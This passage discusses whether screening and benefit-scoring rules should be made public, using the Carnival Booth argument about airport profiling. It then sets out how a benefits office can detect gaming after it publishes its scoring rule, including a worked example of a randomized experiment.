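*Carnival Booth*, a 2002 paper on airport screening by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at MIT, gave another argument for random checks. American airports used a computer profile to choose some passengers for extra searches. Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed out that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless trips to see who was searched.

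Suppose an airport can search 8 of every 100 passengers. If it picks all 8 at random, everyone has an 8% chance of being searched, and past trips reveal nothing about the next one. Now suppose it picks 6 by profile and 2 at random from the other 94. If a member of a group planning an attack flies once without being searched, he knows that he doesn't fit the profile. The group can then choose him to carry out the attack, with only about a 2% chance of being searched. Profiling therefore makes the airport less safe against this group than random searches would, unless the profile picks out every member.

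The group never needed to see the profile, so keeping it secret would not have stopped them. Their method worked only if they noticed the searches and the profile stayed the same between the test flight and the attack. A fraudster learns less from a benefits office that quietly compares his claim with employers' records than from one that holds his payment. Purely random searches would catch fewer of the people who never thought of testing the system.

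### Testing for gaming after release

An office should decide what to measure before it publishes anything, because it will need earlier figures for comparison. It can look for bunching around any disclosed threshold, and use the random checks to see whether errors have become more common among low-scoring claims. Checking the error rate helps separate gaming from honest compliance, which lowers scores without adding errors.

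A small experiment would show more directly whether publication was the cause. Before publishing the full rule generally, the office could send it by letter to some randomly chosen claimants, then check their claims and those of a comparison group that didn't get the letter. Suppose the error rate is 6% among those who got the letter and 4% among the others. With 500 checks in each group, the office would find about 30 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. With 2,000 checks in each, it would find about 120 and 80, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The experiment would measure how ordinary claimants respond, but organised fraudsters might not be among those who got the letter.

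The office should consider publishing less if errors among low-scoring claims rise well above their earlier level and the new errors involve inputs whose weights it has disclosed. If errors rise just as much for undisclosed inputs, the cause is probably something else. Taking the file off the website achieves little because people will have kept copies, so the office also has to change the rule, for example by checking incomes with employers or by using a model trained on the assumption that people will game it. It can then decide how much of the new version to reveal. Because the office can't take back what it has published, it makes sense to start with the less sensitive details and add more later.

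If a year of random checks shows no rise in errors, the office has good reason to release more. It should also release more if caseworkers overturn a large share of its decisions, because outsiders then have more mistakes to find, or if nobody is given access to the restricted tiers. For example, an office that withholds its records from the public because researchers can examine them should reconsider if, after a year, it has let no researchers in.
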